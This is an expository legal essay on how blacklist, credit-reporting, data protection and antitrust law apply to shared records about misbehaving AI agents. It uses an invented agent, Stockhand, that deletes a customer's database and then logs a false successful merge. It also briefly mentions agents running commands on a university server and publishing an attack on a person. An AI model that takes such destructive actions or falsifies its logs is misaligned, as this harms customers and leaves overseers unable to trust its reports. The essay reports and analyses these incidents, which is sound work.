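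Orrick (2014), a law firm, describes a suit by a Californian named Tsang, who had admitted to refund fraud but never been convicted. He argued that Esteem should not have reported it at all, because California barred employers from considering an arrest or detention that didn't lead to a conviction. If he was right, even a truthful entry that met Esteem's own standard could be unlawful to share with an employer in California.

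### *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

The retailers' or wholesalers' association might try to avoid these duties by replacing its entries with a score. A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job applicants, may show whether that could work. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the company in a California state court on January 20, 2026. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

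According to the complaint, Eightfold gives each applicant for a job a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. It allegedly combines the application with the employer's own records and information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. It also allegedly keeps applicants' data and can use it when evaluating them for other jobs. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) also reports an allegation that the software labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their application.

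Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for several jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and wasn't invited to an interview. She says nobody asked for her consent to a consumer report, showed her one or gave her a chance to correct it. She doesn't know what Eightfold collected about her, and parts of the complaint rest only on "information and belief". This weakens her evidence, but people who never see their reports can hardly avoid the problem.

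She argues that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, and its scores are consumer reports, because it assembles and evaluates information about individuals for employers. The Act has no exception for AI. Eightfold agrees that the technology makes no difference but denies being an agency. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarises Eightfold's position that it is a software company that doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports. Eightfold wrote that the Act is a lasting solution to a different problem.

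The dispute is partly about where the information comes from. Eightfold's description would be persuasive if PayPal used software to sort only the applications it had received, because PayPal would then be doing its own screening with a better tool. But if the software also supplied information about an applicant from other employers or public websites, Eightfold would look much more like LexisNexis.

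The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that helps enforce the Act, took a similar view in a 2024 circular. It said a company supplying scores about workers could be assembling or evaluating information if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score, including its other customers. Collecting data on individuals to train a scoring algorithm could also count. The complaint's opening summary quotes both points but doesn't mention that the bureau had withdrawn the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

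The withdrawal did not change the Act, and a court can still adopt the circular's reasoning. But the withdrawal may affect the damages. In *Goode*, DuBois relied partly on a Federal Trade Commission staff report when he found that LexisNexis's reading of the rules on notices was not reckless. Without the circular, Eightfold can more easily argue that its reading was reasonable. If a court agreed, Eightfold would owe only actual losses. If the court instead found a wilful breach and certified a class of one million applicants, Eightfold would owe at least $100 million.

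Eightfold moved the case to a federal court in northern California on March 2, 2026, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. Plaintiffs in federal court must show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), credit files wrongly linked 8,185 people to names on a government list of terrorists and serious criminals. The Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the inaccuracy. A false entry that no employer ever looked up might therefore not support a claim in federal court. California's appeal courts disagree about whether plaintiffs in state court must show a concrete injury (Fliegel and Simons, 2026, *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement*).

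MLex reported on July 9 that Eightfold had filed its reply in support of dismissal. On October 1, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the case as testing its theory, so the judge had probably not decided the main question by then.

A victory for Eightfold would not help the wholesalers' association much, because Eightfold's defence is that it does not pass one employer's records to another, and the association's database would exist to do that. A victory for the plaintiffs would make it harder for the association to avoid its duties by giving members a number instead of an entry. If Brackley received only a "reliability score" of 1.5 for Farrow, based on Wexcombe's report about the tiles, Farrow would need to see that report even more than if Brackley had received the full entry.

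### State laws against blacklisting

Some states also criminalize certain kinds of blacklisting, even when no consumer reporting agency is involved. California and Texas differ considerably in what they forbid.

In California, section 1050 of the Labor Code makes it a misdemeanour for an employer to use misrepresentation to prevent, or try to prevent, a former employee from getting work. The worker can sue for three times their losses. Section 1053 allows an employer to give a truthful statement of why someone left or lost their job, "upon special request". If the employer volunteers the statement, or includes a mark or sign that conveys something different from the words, a court can treat that as initial evidence of a violation, which the employer would have to answer. A coded symbol meaning "do not hire" on an otherwise innocent reference would be such a mark.

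Section 52.031 of the Texas Labor Code bars anyone from putting a former employee's name on a list, or publishing it, to prevent that person from getting work elsewhere. The penalty is a fine of $50 to $250, 30 to 90 days in jail, or both. Unlike the UK Regulations, this rule doesn't require any connection with a union. But an employer may give a truthful written statement of the reason for a dismissal if the worker or a prospective employer asks for one, and nobody can sue for libel over that statement.

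Meta's internal "do not hire" labels would not fit the Texas definition if Meta used them only for its own hiring, because the law concerns work with other employers. An exclusion list of people comes much closer to fitting it. If forty Texan wholesalers put Farrow on a list and agreed that none of them would hire him, a prosecutor could use the agreement as evidence that they meant to keep him out of work. The fact that he had taken the tiles might not help them, since the exception for truthful statements covers answers to requests, not lists.

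How the wholesalers shared the information could also matter in California. If Brackley asked about Farrow after he applied and Wexcombe sent a truthful account of his dismissal, the exchange would fit section 1053 well. Searching the association's database for his name might also count as a request, though the wholesalers would have to argue that the association was answering on Wexcombe's behalf. A weekly email telling all forty members who had been dismissed that week would be much harder to defend, because nobody would have asked about Farrow.

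## Whom do these laws protect when the record is about an AI system?

An AI system has no rights under any of these laws. The UK ban on blacklists protects people who have work or want it, US credit-reporting law protects individuals, and data protection law covers only data that relates to a living person. If Wexcombe Tiles posted a false record about Stockhand, the agent could not ask for a copy, dispute the entry or claim compensation. But some entries about Stockhand are also about Jonas Dray, who set it up, and he could challenge those.

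### US states that deny AI personhood

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, so lawmakers could in principle make AI systems legal persons too. Several US states have tried to rule this out.

Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. Under it, artificial intelligence, animals, objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood" (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). Utah followed in 2024. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, weather and astronomical objects. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines those entities to include the courts and the legislature, although the legislature could presumably repeal its own ban. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which seeks legal rights for animals, has sued to overturn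 Utah's law. The case was still pending in June 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026).

Tennessee's newer law only changes a definition. The bill tracker FastDemocracy summarises it as excluding AI, algorithms, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. Orrick dates the law April 23, 2026, although The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending two months later.

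*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts related bills in twelve states since 2022 and says four have passed, in Idaho, Utah, Tennessee and North Dakota. But Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban from its bill before passing it in 2023, leaving a general definition of "person". *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) says at least four states explicitly prohibit AI personhood. That count therefore looks a little high, since Idaho and Utah ban it outright and Tennessee comes close.

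Other states have only bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, but Legilist's *HB 3546* shows no action after April 21. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient, but there is no sign that it has passed. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator proposed a law in September confirming that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability.

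These laws make little difference to no-rehire records. Stockhand has no rights under the federal credit-reporting Act, whether or not Utah keeps its ban.

### The case for and against legal standing

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) worry that treating software as a person would let companies avoid responsibility. They cite Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could have a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this, but the argument might have worked if chatbots had been legal persons. Pellow & Dray could then have told Wexcombe to sue Stockhand, which has no money.

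Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that software agents can't face the financial and criminal penalties that human agents can face for exceeding their authority. They would rather train agents to stay within their users' wishes, and in a later article they add technical limits on what other systems let an agent do.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Under maritime law, when a ship causes damage and its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest courts could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

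Leibo and colleagues see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide as it finds useful. For example, an agent could face penalties without having the right to vote. Nobody would have to decide whether the agent was conscious, but it would need a stable name or address, as it would for a no-rehire record. By the same reasoning, lawmakers could give an agent a narrow right to answer accusations, though Leibo and colleagues don't propose one for agents listed in such records.

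Desai and Riedl's objection is strongest when an agent has a seller, as Stockhand does, while the ship analogy is strongest when an agent has no owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a way to deal with ownerless agents without making them legal persons. Its register would refuse any agent with unclear ownership. If a registered agent later lost its owner, its authority would end when its credential expired, and participating systems would then turn it away. This depends on websites checking credentials.

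Delaware may test another approach, described in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). An AI agent would manage the daily affairs of an "artificial intelligence company". The company could own property and sue in its own name, but it would have to keep a log of its activities, and officials could suspend it. Neither writer is neutral, since Nay runs the company leading the project and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The legislature will not consider the plan until 2027, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026).

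If such a company ran Stockhand, the company might be able to sue over a false record. But it would still be a company, like the A-corp, so it would gain none of the credit-reporting or data protection rights that belong to living people. Hoel and Aguirre oppose the idea because it would give an AI agent corporate rights in practice, and they expect each new right to make the next one easier to grant until people lose control. They also want AI systems registered, with a natural person in control of each, which can be done without settling the argument about personhood.

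Other people would give AI systems rights for the systems' own sake. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Rost doesn't consider any current system a strong candidate for consciousness. He objects to the state laws mainly because they don't expire and have no mechanism for reviewing new science. Hoel and Aguirre think that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious and that any consciousness they had would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because the systems work in swarms.

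*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) describes how a government might treat an AI system fairly if it did count as a person. If the system caused serious harm, officials could quarantine it at once, but a trial would follow, with a designated agent representing the system. Officials would have to review any suspension periodically, because permanent suspension amounts to deletion. They might also have to show that no newer alignment method could fix the problem without harming the system's autonomy.

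Nobody seems to have argued that an AI system has a right to contest an entry on a private list. A model that every customer refuses to run is as idle as one that a government has suspended, so the two cases are somewhat alike, but customers don't owe a model any work. A simpler reason to hear a reply is that the record might be wrong, and Pellow & Dray can give that reply without anyone deciding whether Stockhand has interests of its own.

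### Wexcombe's record, field by field

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in amended form after leaving the EU, governs the use of personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to someone if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The court counted an examiner's comments on an exam as the candidate's personal data. A comment on Dray's work could therefore be data about Dray, even if it mostly describes software.

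The US test depends more on how people use the entry, for example whether an employer consults it when hiring.

| Entry | Personal data in the EU and UK? | Consumer report in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Tessamine 2, from Tessamine Labs | No | No |
| Stockhand 1.4 | Not by itself; probably, if a sole trader sells it | Only if someone uses it to judge an individual |
| Pellow & Dray | Arguable, because the name points to two people | Not if the reader is just choosing a supplier |
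| Set up by Jonas Dray | Yes | Possibly, if he applies for a job |
| Instruction from the office manager | Yes, because her job title identifies her | Possibly, if she applies for a job |
| Deletion and false log entries | Yes, if the record links them to Dray | Possibly, if he applies for a job |
| Server log and agent's log | Yes, if anything in them identifies someone | Usually not |
| Lost data and revoked access | Not by themselves | No |
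| Reply | Yes, if it identifies its writer | Usually not |
| Reported by the office manager | Yes | Possibly, if she applies for a job |
| Do not use again | Only if it concerns a person or a sole trader's business | Possibly, if it advises against hiring someone |

The legal status of the agent's entry would change if Dray worked alone and had never set up a company. "Stockhand deleted a database" would then be a statement about one man's product, and it could cost him his income. A regulator would probably treat the entry as personal data. In the US, it might count as a consumer report if a wholesaler read it before hiring him as a contractor.

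The GDPR generally doesn't cover data about companies such as Pellow & Dray. But in *Schecke* (2010), a case about publishing farm subsidies, the Court of Justice accepted that a business could claim data protection rights to the extent that its official name identified people. Pellow & Dray could try the same argument, although the business in *Schecke* was a partnership named after its partners, not a company. Tessamine Labs couldn't, because its name doesn't identify anyone.

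Dray's name is clearly personal data. If he later applied to Brackley Supply for a job and Brackley searched the American association's AI records for his name, the association could count as a consumer reporting agency. It could forbid members to use the records for hiring, but an unenforced rule might not protect it. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission settled charges against Filiquarian, which sold criminal-record searches through phone apps. The company had a disclaimer against using the results for hiring, but its advertisements promoted that use.

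A record about an AI system can identify its operator even if it leaves out the operator's name. Wikipedia banned an AI agent called TomWikiAssist that had been editing the site, and 404 Media reported that its operator was the chief technology officer of a financial company, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*. A record that gave his employer and job title would identify him as surely as his name would.

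It is less obvious whether user accounts are personal data. Suppose the log shows that "user 4471" approved the merge. Wexcombe knows who that is, so the number is personal data for Wexcombe, but it may not be for another wholesaler. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for someone who has no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. But if Wexcombe has only one office manager, another wholesaler could probably work out who user 4471 is.

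Prompts and logs are the parts of a record that investigators need most, and they also hold the most personal data. A prompt might read, "Merge the two Osborne accounts, she's back at her old address after the operation." That sentence contains a customer's name, her move and her health, and health data has extra protection. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), who consulted 23 experts about reporting security incidents, want reports to cover an agent's full message history, its reasoning, its tool use and what it read from or wrote to memory. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the GDPR principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary.

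*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) suggests a reasonable compromise. The incident report would contain a redacted log, and the developer or deployer would keep the complete one in case an investigator asked for it. In Wexcombe's case, another wholesaler could see that the agent deleted the database and then logged a successful merge, without learning anything about Mrs Osborne.

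A whistleblower also needs protection. Imagine that an engineer at Tessamine Labs tells the association that the company knew its model sometimes deleted databases. The association might leave her name out but mention a test that only three people saw. Her colleagues could then guess who she was, so her account would still be personal data.

### What a British association would owe Dray

If the association is British and its record names Dray, it first needs a lawful basis for using his data. Consent is impractical, because he could refuse or withdraw it later. The association would probably rely on legitimate interests. For that, it must have a legitimate purpose, it must need the data for that purpose, and Dray's interests and rights must not outweigh the purpose.

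Warning wholesalers about data loss is a legitimate purpose. Naming Dray probably fails the second step, necessity, because members can avoid Stockhand without knowing who set it up. If he were a sole trader, his name might be necessary, and the association would have to weigh the warning against the harm to him. A findings exchange would be easier to justify than an exclusion list, because its members can read his reply and keep the product, while being put on an exclusion list could end his business after one incident.

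The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations skip the balancing step for a few purposes, including preventing crime. Recording that an agent deleted a database by accident doesn't prevent a crime, so the association would still have to do the balancing.

The association must also tell Dray about the entry. Because it got his data from Wexcombe, it must do so within a month, and no later than when it first passes the data to someone else. It has to explain why it holds the data, how long it will keep the data and where the data came from. The association doesn't have to write to everyone if that would take disproportionate effort. It might use this exception for hundreds of customers named in a log, though it would do better to black out their names.

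The duty to reveal the source could expose a whistleblower. The association could name Wexcombe as the source instead of its office manager. If Dray asked for a copy of his data, UK law would usually let the association withhold details that identify her, unless she agreed to their disclosure or it was reasonable to disclose them without her agreement. In a firm with two employees, though, these protections would not do much to hide her identity.

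The rules are stricter for data about criminal convictions and offences, which under UK law expressly includes allegations. A record of Claude Mythos Preview running commands on a university's server is not an allegation that any particular person committed a crime, but "Dray sent an agent to break into the server" would be. To keep such an entry, a private association in the EU would need a specific law authorising it, with safeguards, and a British one would have to meet one of the conditions in the Data Protection Act 2018. An association could avoid most of these requirements by describing the agent's actions and leaving accusations against people to the police.

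Entries about people must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. If Dray says that Wexcombe's office manager switched off the backups herself, he can ask the association to correct the record and to stop using his data in most ways while it checks. Such disputes are likely to be common, since it is also debatable who acted in many of the Agent Incident Registry's records. An accurate entry also gives the version number, because "Stockhand deletes databases" may no longer be true after Pellow & Dray fix it.

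Even if the entry is accurate, Dray can object to it. The association must then stop using his data unless it shows compelling reasons that override his interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If his objection succeeds, he can have the data erased, and the association must normally tell the members who received it about the erasure. Tessamine Labs has none of these rights and would have to rely on other law, such as defamation.

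A public registry might avoid some of these duties under exemptions for journalism or research. A members-only service for vetting suppliers would have more trouble claiming the journalism exemption.

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping an entry. The association must decide how long it needs the data and be able to justify that decision. Dray's name will probably stop being useful once nobody sells that version of Stockhand, but the technical lesson could remain useful for much longer. The association could delete the name and keep the rest.

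Companies may also delete logs too soon. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's default of storing customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and longer for violations of its usage policies. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could have lost the evidence of a similar incident before anyone looked. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short for a gradual attack.

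### Registries that promise permanence

Some registries have a policy of never deleting anything. GhostShell lets people register agents that keep the same identity over time, but not temporary ones such as single coding sessions. Its *Registry Policy* describes its records as "permanent by design". If the project closes, it will try to have its public registry preserved in a permanent archive. It doesn't verify what people submit. GhostShell isn't a list of misbehaving agents, but someone could easily run such a list on the same terms.

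Despite its slogan, GhostShell will consider removing a record on four grounds: personal information submitted in error, impersonation, a legal requirement, or a credible safety or security risk. If the GDPR applied and Dray had a right to erasure, his request would fit the legal ground. But a copy in an outside archive would be harder to remove because he would have to persuade the archive too.

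GhostShell also keeps the name, city and recovery email of an agent's custodian off its public pages. This protects custodians from casual searches, but the GDPR still applies to the privately stored data. The four grounds don't include ordinary mistakes. If a record falsely said that Stockhand had deleted a database, and contained nothing about a person, Pellow & Dray would need another legal reason for GhostShell to remove it.

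Entries on a blockchain are harder to delete. ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for rating agents, has had working registries since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). Revoking a rating adds a new entry but leaves the old one in the chain's history. If a customer wrote Dray's name into a rating, the name would remain there even after the rating was revoked.

Much of what these registries preserve may not be worth keeping. Permanent records stop people from hiding old complaints, but people can still add false praise. By September 1, 2026, the reputation registry had recorded 505,567 pieces of feedback from 21,872 addresses, or about 23 each, according to *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025). A single address wrote every entry on one blockchain, Gnosis. *AgentValve* reports that one top rating would lift the median rated agent above a score of 90 on each blockchain studied.

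The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. It advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if this would conflict with data protection principles. A registry could instead put the incident number on the chain and keep the names in an ordinary file that it can delete. Replacing Dray's name with its hash would give him little protection, since anyone who suspected him could hash "Jonas Dray" and check whether the result matched the hash on the chain.

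### When removing names is enough

If nobody can reasonably identify a person from a record, the GDPR no longer applies to it. The association could then keep the record forever and publish it. Deleting names is easy, but the remaining details can still identify someone.

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing narrative with broad categories, each containing enough reports to hide any one of them. But a combination of broad categories can still isolate a single report. Suppose the association has 400 reports and publishes the sector, type of task and month for each. Eight sectors, ten types of task and twelve months make 960 combinations. If the reports were spread evenly at random, about two-thirds would be the only report in their combination. With four sectors, five types of task and only the year, there would be 20 combinations, with an average of 20 reports in each.

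If an incident is unusual enough, even a broad description can identify the person involved. "An agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code" doesn't name Scott Shambaugh, but anyone who followed the story would recognise him. The association might have to describe such an incident only as "an agent published harmful statements about a person", or show the details only to members with a good reason to see them.

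Publishing only totals also has a weakness. Suppose the association shows a category once it contains five reports. A competitor who suspects that Pellow & Dray have had an incident could file four false reports in the right category. If the category then appears, the competitor knows it contains at least one other report. Pustozerova and colleagues warn about attacks of this kind. To guard against them, the association would have to check who files reports as well as what it publishes.

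Removing names would make an exclusion list useless, because the list has to identify the product to refuse. When a sole trader sells that product, the list can hardly avoid holding personal data. A findings exchange could still describe the deletion and the false log entries without names, and a wholesaler could use that description to tighten its own agent's permissions without knowing about Stockhand or Jonas Dray.

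## May competing developers agree to exclude a listed system?

An exclusion list that named only Stockhand or Tessamine 2 would largely fall outside the laws on blacklists, credit reporting and personal data, because those laws protect people. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) also protects companies. It limits what firms may agree among themselves, and a company that loses business because of an unlawful agreement can sue. A single wholesaler may stop using Stockhand for almost any reason, but if forty wholesalers promise each other not to use it, they may have formed a group boycott, which is an agreement among competitors not to deal with a particular firm.

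The main US rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes two ways courts apply it. They treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, so proof of the agreement is enough and no justification is considered. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The members of an exclusion list would strongly prefer the rule of reason, because under the per se rule they could not defend themselves by proving that Stockhand had deleted a database.

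A successful plaintiff gets three times its losses. If an unlawful boycott cost Pellow & Dray $200,000 in profit, they could claim $600,000 plus legal costs and collect the whole sum from any one of the forty.

### From the lumber list to the stationers

The closest precedent for an exclusion list is *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914). Retail lumber dealers in the eastern US objected to wholesalers who sold directly to consumers, and their associations regularly sent members a confidential list of these wholesalers. No retailer had promised to stop buying from a listed wholesaler, and none faced a penalty for continuing to buy. The Supreme Court still found an unlawful conspiracy. Each retailer was free to drop a wholesaler for its own reasons, but the Court thought it obvious why the associations kept circulating the names: "he is blind indeed who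 does not see the purpose". An association therefore can't avoid liability just by labeling its list "for information only".

Eleven years later, in *Cement Manufacturers' Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Court allowed a different group of competitors to share names. Cement makers commonly let a building contractor reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price, without obliging the contractor to take it. Some contractors reserved the full amount from several makers. A contractor who needed 1,000 barrels could reserve that many from each of five makers and, if the price rose, claim all 5,000 at the old price. The makers' association sent people to check how much cement each job needed and told its members what they found. It also circulated the names of customers who were behind with their payments. The Court saw nothing unlawful in sharing facts that helped to prevent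 fraud. The government had not shown that the members agreed on whom to refuse or what credit terms to offer.

Neither association had a written promise from its members, so something else must separate the two cases. The lumber dealers listed firms for competing with them, and the list was of little use except for deciding whom to avoid. A cement maker could respond to its association's reports in several ways, such as delivering only what the job required or asking for cash. A full report on Stockhand resembles the cement reports because it describes a real loss and lets a reader respond by removing a permission. A bare list of agents marked "do not use again" is closer to the lumber list, particularly if some members sell agents themselves.

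Real wrongdoing by the listed firm doesn't justify a boycott. In the 1930s, members of the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of American dress designers and makers, tried to stop cheap copies of their designs by refusing to sell to shops that stocked the copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, ran tribunals with a right of appeal, and signed up about 12,000 retailers, many of whom joined unwillingly. Its members sold more than 60% of the dresses in the higher price range. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court condemned the scheme without considering whether it was reasonable. The Court held that even if state law had made copying illegal, the Guild could not act as a private court to punish it.

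This should discourage anyone who thinks of an exclusion list as discipline for AI companies. If the wholesalers gave Pellow & Dray a hearing and an appeal before they all refused Stockhand for a year, they would be offering much the same process as the Guild did.

A list of approved products can shut a firm out, just as a list of banned ones can. Radiant Burners, which made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings, applied twice for the American Gas Association's seal of approval and failed both times. Gas utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for its burners. The company alleged that the tests weren't objective and that competitors within the association had influenced them. Lower courts dismissed the complaint, but in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke* (1961) the Supreme Court let it proceed, without deciding whether the burner was safe or the allegations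 were true. An association that tested AI agents and published the results, but left members free to use agents that failed, would be much less restrictive. The arrangement would be closer to the gas case if competing developers designed the test and the cloud companies in the association refused to run any agent that failed.

The Court became less hostile to joint refusals in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). Northwest was a purchasing cooperative owned by about 100 office-supply retailers. In 1978 it expelled one of them, Pacific, without notice, an explanation or a hearing. Pacific thought the cooperative was punishing it for running a competing wholesale business, while Northwest said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices but lost its share of the profits, which had come to about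 $10,000 in its last year. The Court refused to condemn the expulsion automatically. It described three features that boycotts it had found illegal per se often shared:

- The boycott cut a competitor off from supplies, customers or facilities that it needed in order to compete.
- The firms taking part had a dominant position in the market.
- They had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better.

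A boycott can be illegal per se without having all three features. But if its members have no market power and control nothing the target needs, a court will normally weigh its effects. The lack of a hearing did not decide the matter either way.

Even when a court weighs the effects, it may not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an argument against competition itself. The wholesalers would do better to argue that sharing reports helps buyers compare products, which makes sellers compete harder on reliability. This is a good argument for the reports but a much weaker one for a promise to refuse Stockhand, since buyers could compare products without the promise.

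### The wholesalers decide alone, or promise

Suppose first that the forty wholesalers run a findings exchange, in which Wexcombe's report goes to the other thirty-nine and each decides for itself whether to keep using Stockhand. The *Cement* case supports this arrangement fairly directly. It would probably remain lawful even if all thirty-nine dropped Stockhand within a week, because wholesalers who read the same alarming report may well reach the same decision independently, and courts require evidence of an agreement, not just similar conduct. But the members could easily create that evidence. If they asked in a group chat who was still using Stockhand, and a run of cancellations followed, it would look a lot like the lumber dealers' scheme. Members also should not share what they pay for Stockhand or which product they plan to buy next, because competitors who exchange prices and plans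 can break the law without boycotting anyone.

If the members promise to refuse any listed agent, Pellow & Dray no longer have to prove that an agreement exists, but the promise may still be lawful. The wholesalers compete with each other, not with Pellow & Dray, and if 4,000 wholesalers might buy Stockhand, the forty members are 1% of the market. A court would therefore presumably apply the rule of reason. Pellow & Dray would probably lose under that rule, because they would have to show that the promise harmed competition generally, not just their own sales, before the wholesalers had to justify anything.

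The result could change if 3,200 of the 4,000 wholesalers joined and five companies with rival stock agents helped run the list. Those five would gain the sales that Stockhand lost, and Pellow & Dray would have few customers left to approach.

A list run by leading developers would be riskier still. For example, several of Tessamine Labs' competitors, including the cloud companies through which most customers rent models, might agree to stop offering Tessamine 2 after reading about the deleted database.

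| | Forty small wholesalers refuse Stockhand | Rival developers and cloud companies refuse Tessamine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the listed firm compete with members? | No | Yes |
| Can it sell without them? | Yes, to 3,960 other wholesalers | Only with difficulty |
| What do members gain? | Less risk to their data | Less risk, and the listed firm's customers |
| How would a US court probably treat the promise? | By weighing its effects | By condemning it, or weighing it with great suspicion |

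The developers could show that everything in the report was true and still lose. It therefore seems sensible that the Frontier Model Forum's permitted uses for shared information do not mention dropping a competitor's model. Each company could still decide on its own to stop offering Tessamine 2, and customers would get most of the same protection if several did so. An agreement does have a practical advantage, because a cloud company that acts alone may lose customers to another that keeps the model, and may therefore hesitate even when the danger is serious. But protecting members from competition over safety is close to what the engineers wanted in 1978.

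### Credit registers and Slovak banks

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the EU's equivalent of section 1 of the Sherman Act. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the Court of Justice considered a register that would let Spanish lenders see whether applicants had defaulted on earlier loans. The court held that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot tell which competitor supplied the information, and all lenders can use the register on equal terms. Some borrowers would pay more or be unable to borrow, but lenders as a group would make fewer bad loans and borrowers overall could benefit.

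The forty wholesalers could meet these conditions if they let competing wholesalers join and removed Wexcombe's name from the version that members see. Developers of the most capable models would have trouble with the first condition because there are so few of them. In an exchange with only six members, the others might still be able to work out who made a report after the name was removed. Failing a condition doesn't make an exchange unlawful, but its members would need to examine its effects much more carefully.

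The court has been stricter about agreements to refuse business. In 2007, three large Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency-exchange firm that was taking business from them. One of the banks argued that Akcenta had been operating in Slovakia without the necessary licence. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), the Court of Justice held that this made no difference, because enforcing the licensing rules was a job for public authorities, not Akcenta's competitors. The American dress designers had lost on much the same point in 1941.

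In its current guidelines on cooperation between competitors, adopted in 2023, the European Commission is most concerned about information that reduces uncertainty about what a competitor will do next, such as future prices, capacity or commercial plans. Even a single disclosure can raise this concern, and the Commission presumes that a company which receives such information and stays in the market will take it into account. An account of how an agent deleted a database last March reveals little of this kind, but it would reveal more if it mentioned Wexcombe's plans for replacing Stockhand.

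The guidelines' chapter on sustainability also contains an example that fits the invented case well. Competitors may generally set up a database of suppliers with sustainable or unsustainable practices if it neither requires nor forbids them to buy from any supplier. By analogy, a database of agents that have deleted customers' data should be acceptable on the same condition. The Commission did not write the example with AI in mind, so a cautious association would find it helpful but would not treat it as permission.

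### What frontier developers risk

Felstead's paper on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, identifies four antitrust risks in safety cooperation: agreements to restrict output, fix prices or divide up markets, and exchanges of commercially sensitive information. Group boycotts are not among the four, but his discussion of output restrictions comes close. It examines a proposal by Alaga and Schuett for developers to pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, which could take four forms:

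- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little risk because there is no agreement.
- Developers sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails. A court could well treat this as an output restriction and condemn it per se.
- Each developer makes a separate commitment to the same outside auditor, who tells them all when a model fails. The risk remains, because one company's failure still stops another's work, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies to argue for the rule of reason.
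- A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

If the forty wholesalers each signed a separate contract giving their association sole power to decide which agents to list, and each knew the others would do the same, a court would probably see one agreement among forty competitors. An independent reviewer would still be useful, because it would prevent the sellers of rival agents from putting Stockhand on the list.

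Felstead thinks most other cooperation, including sharing incident reports and testing models jointly, is unlikely to raise serious concerns and would probably survive the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. But he thinks companies may avoid lawful cooperation because an investigation would be expensive and nobody has told them where the limits are.

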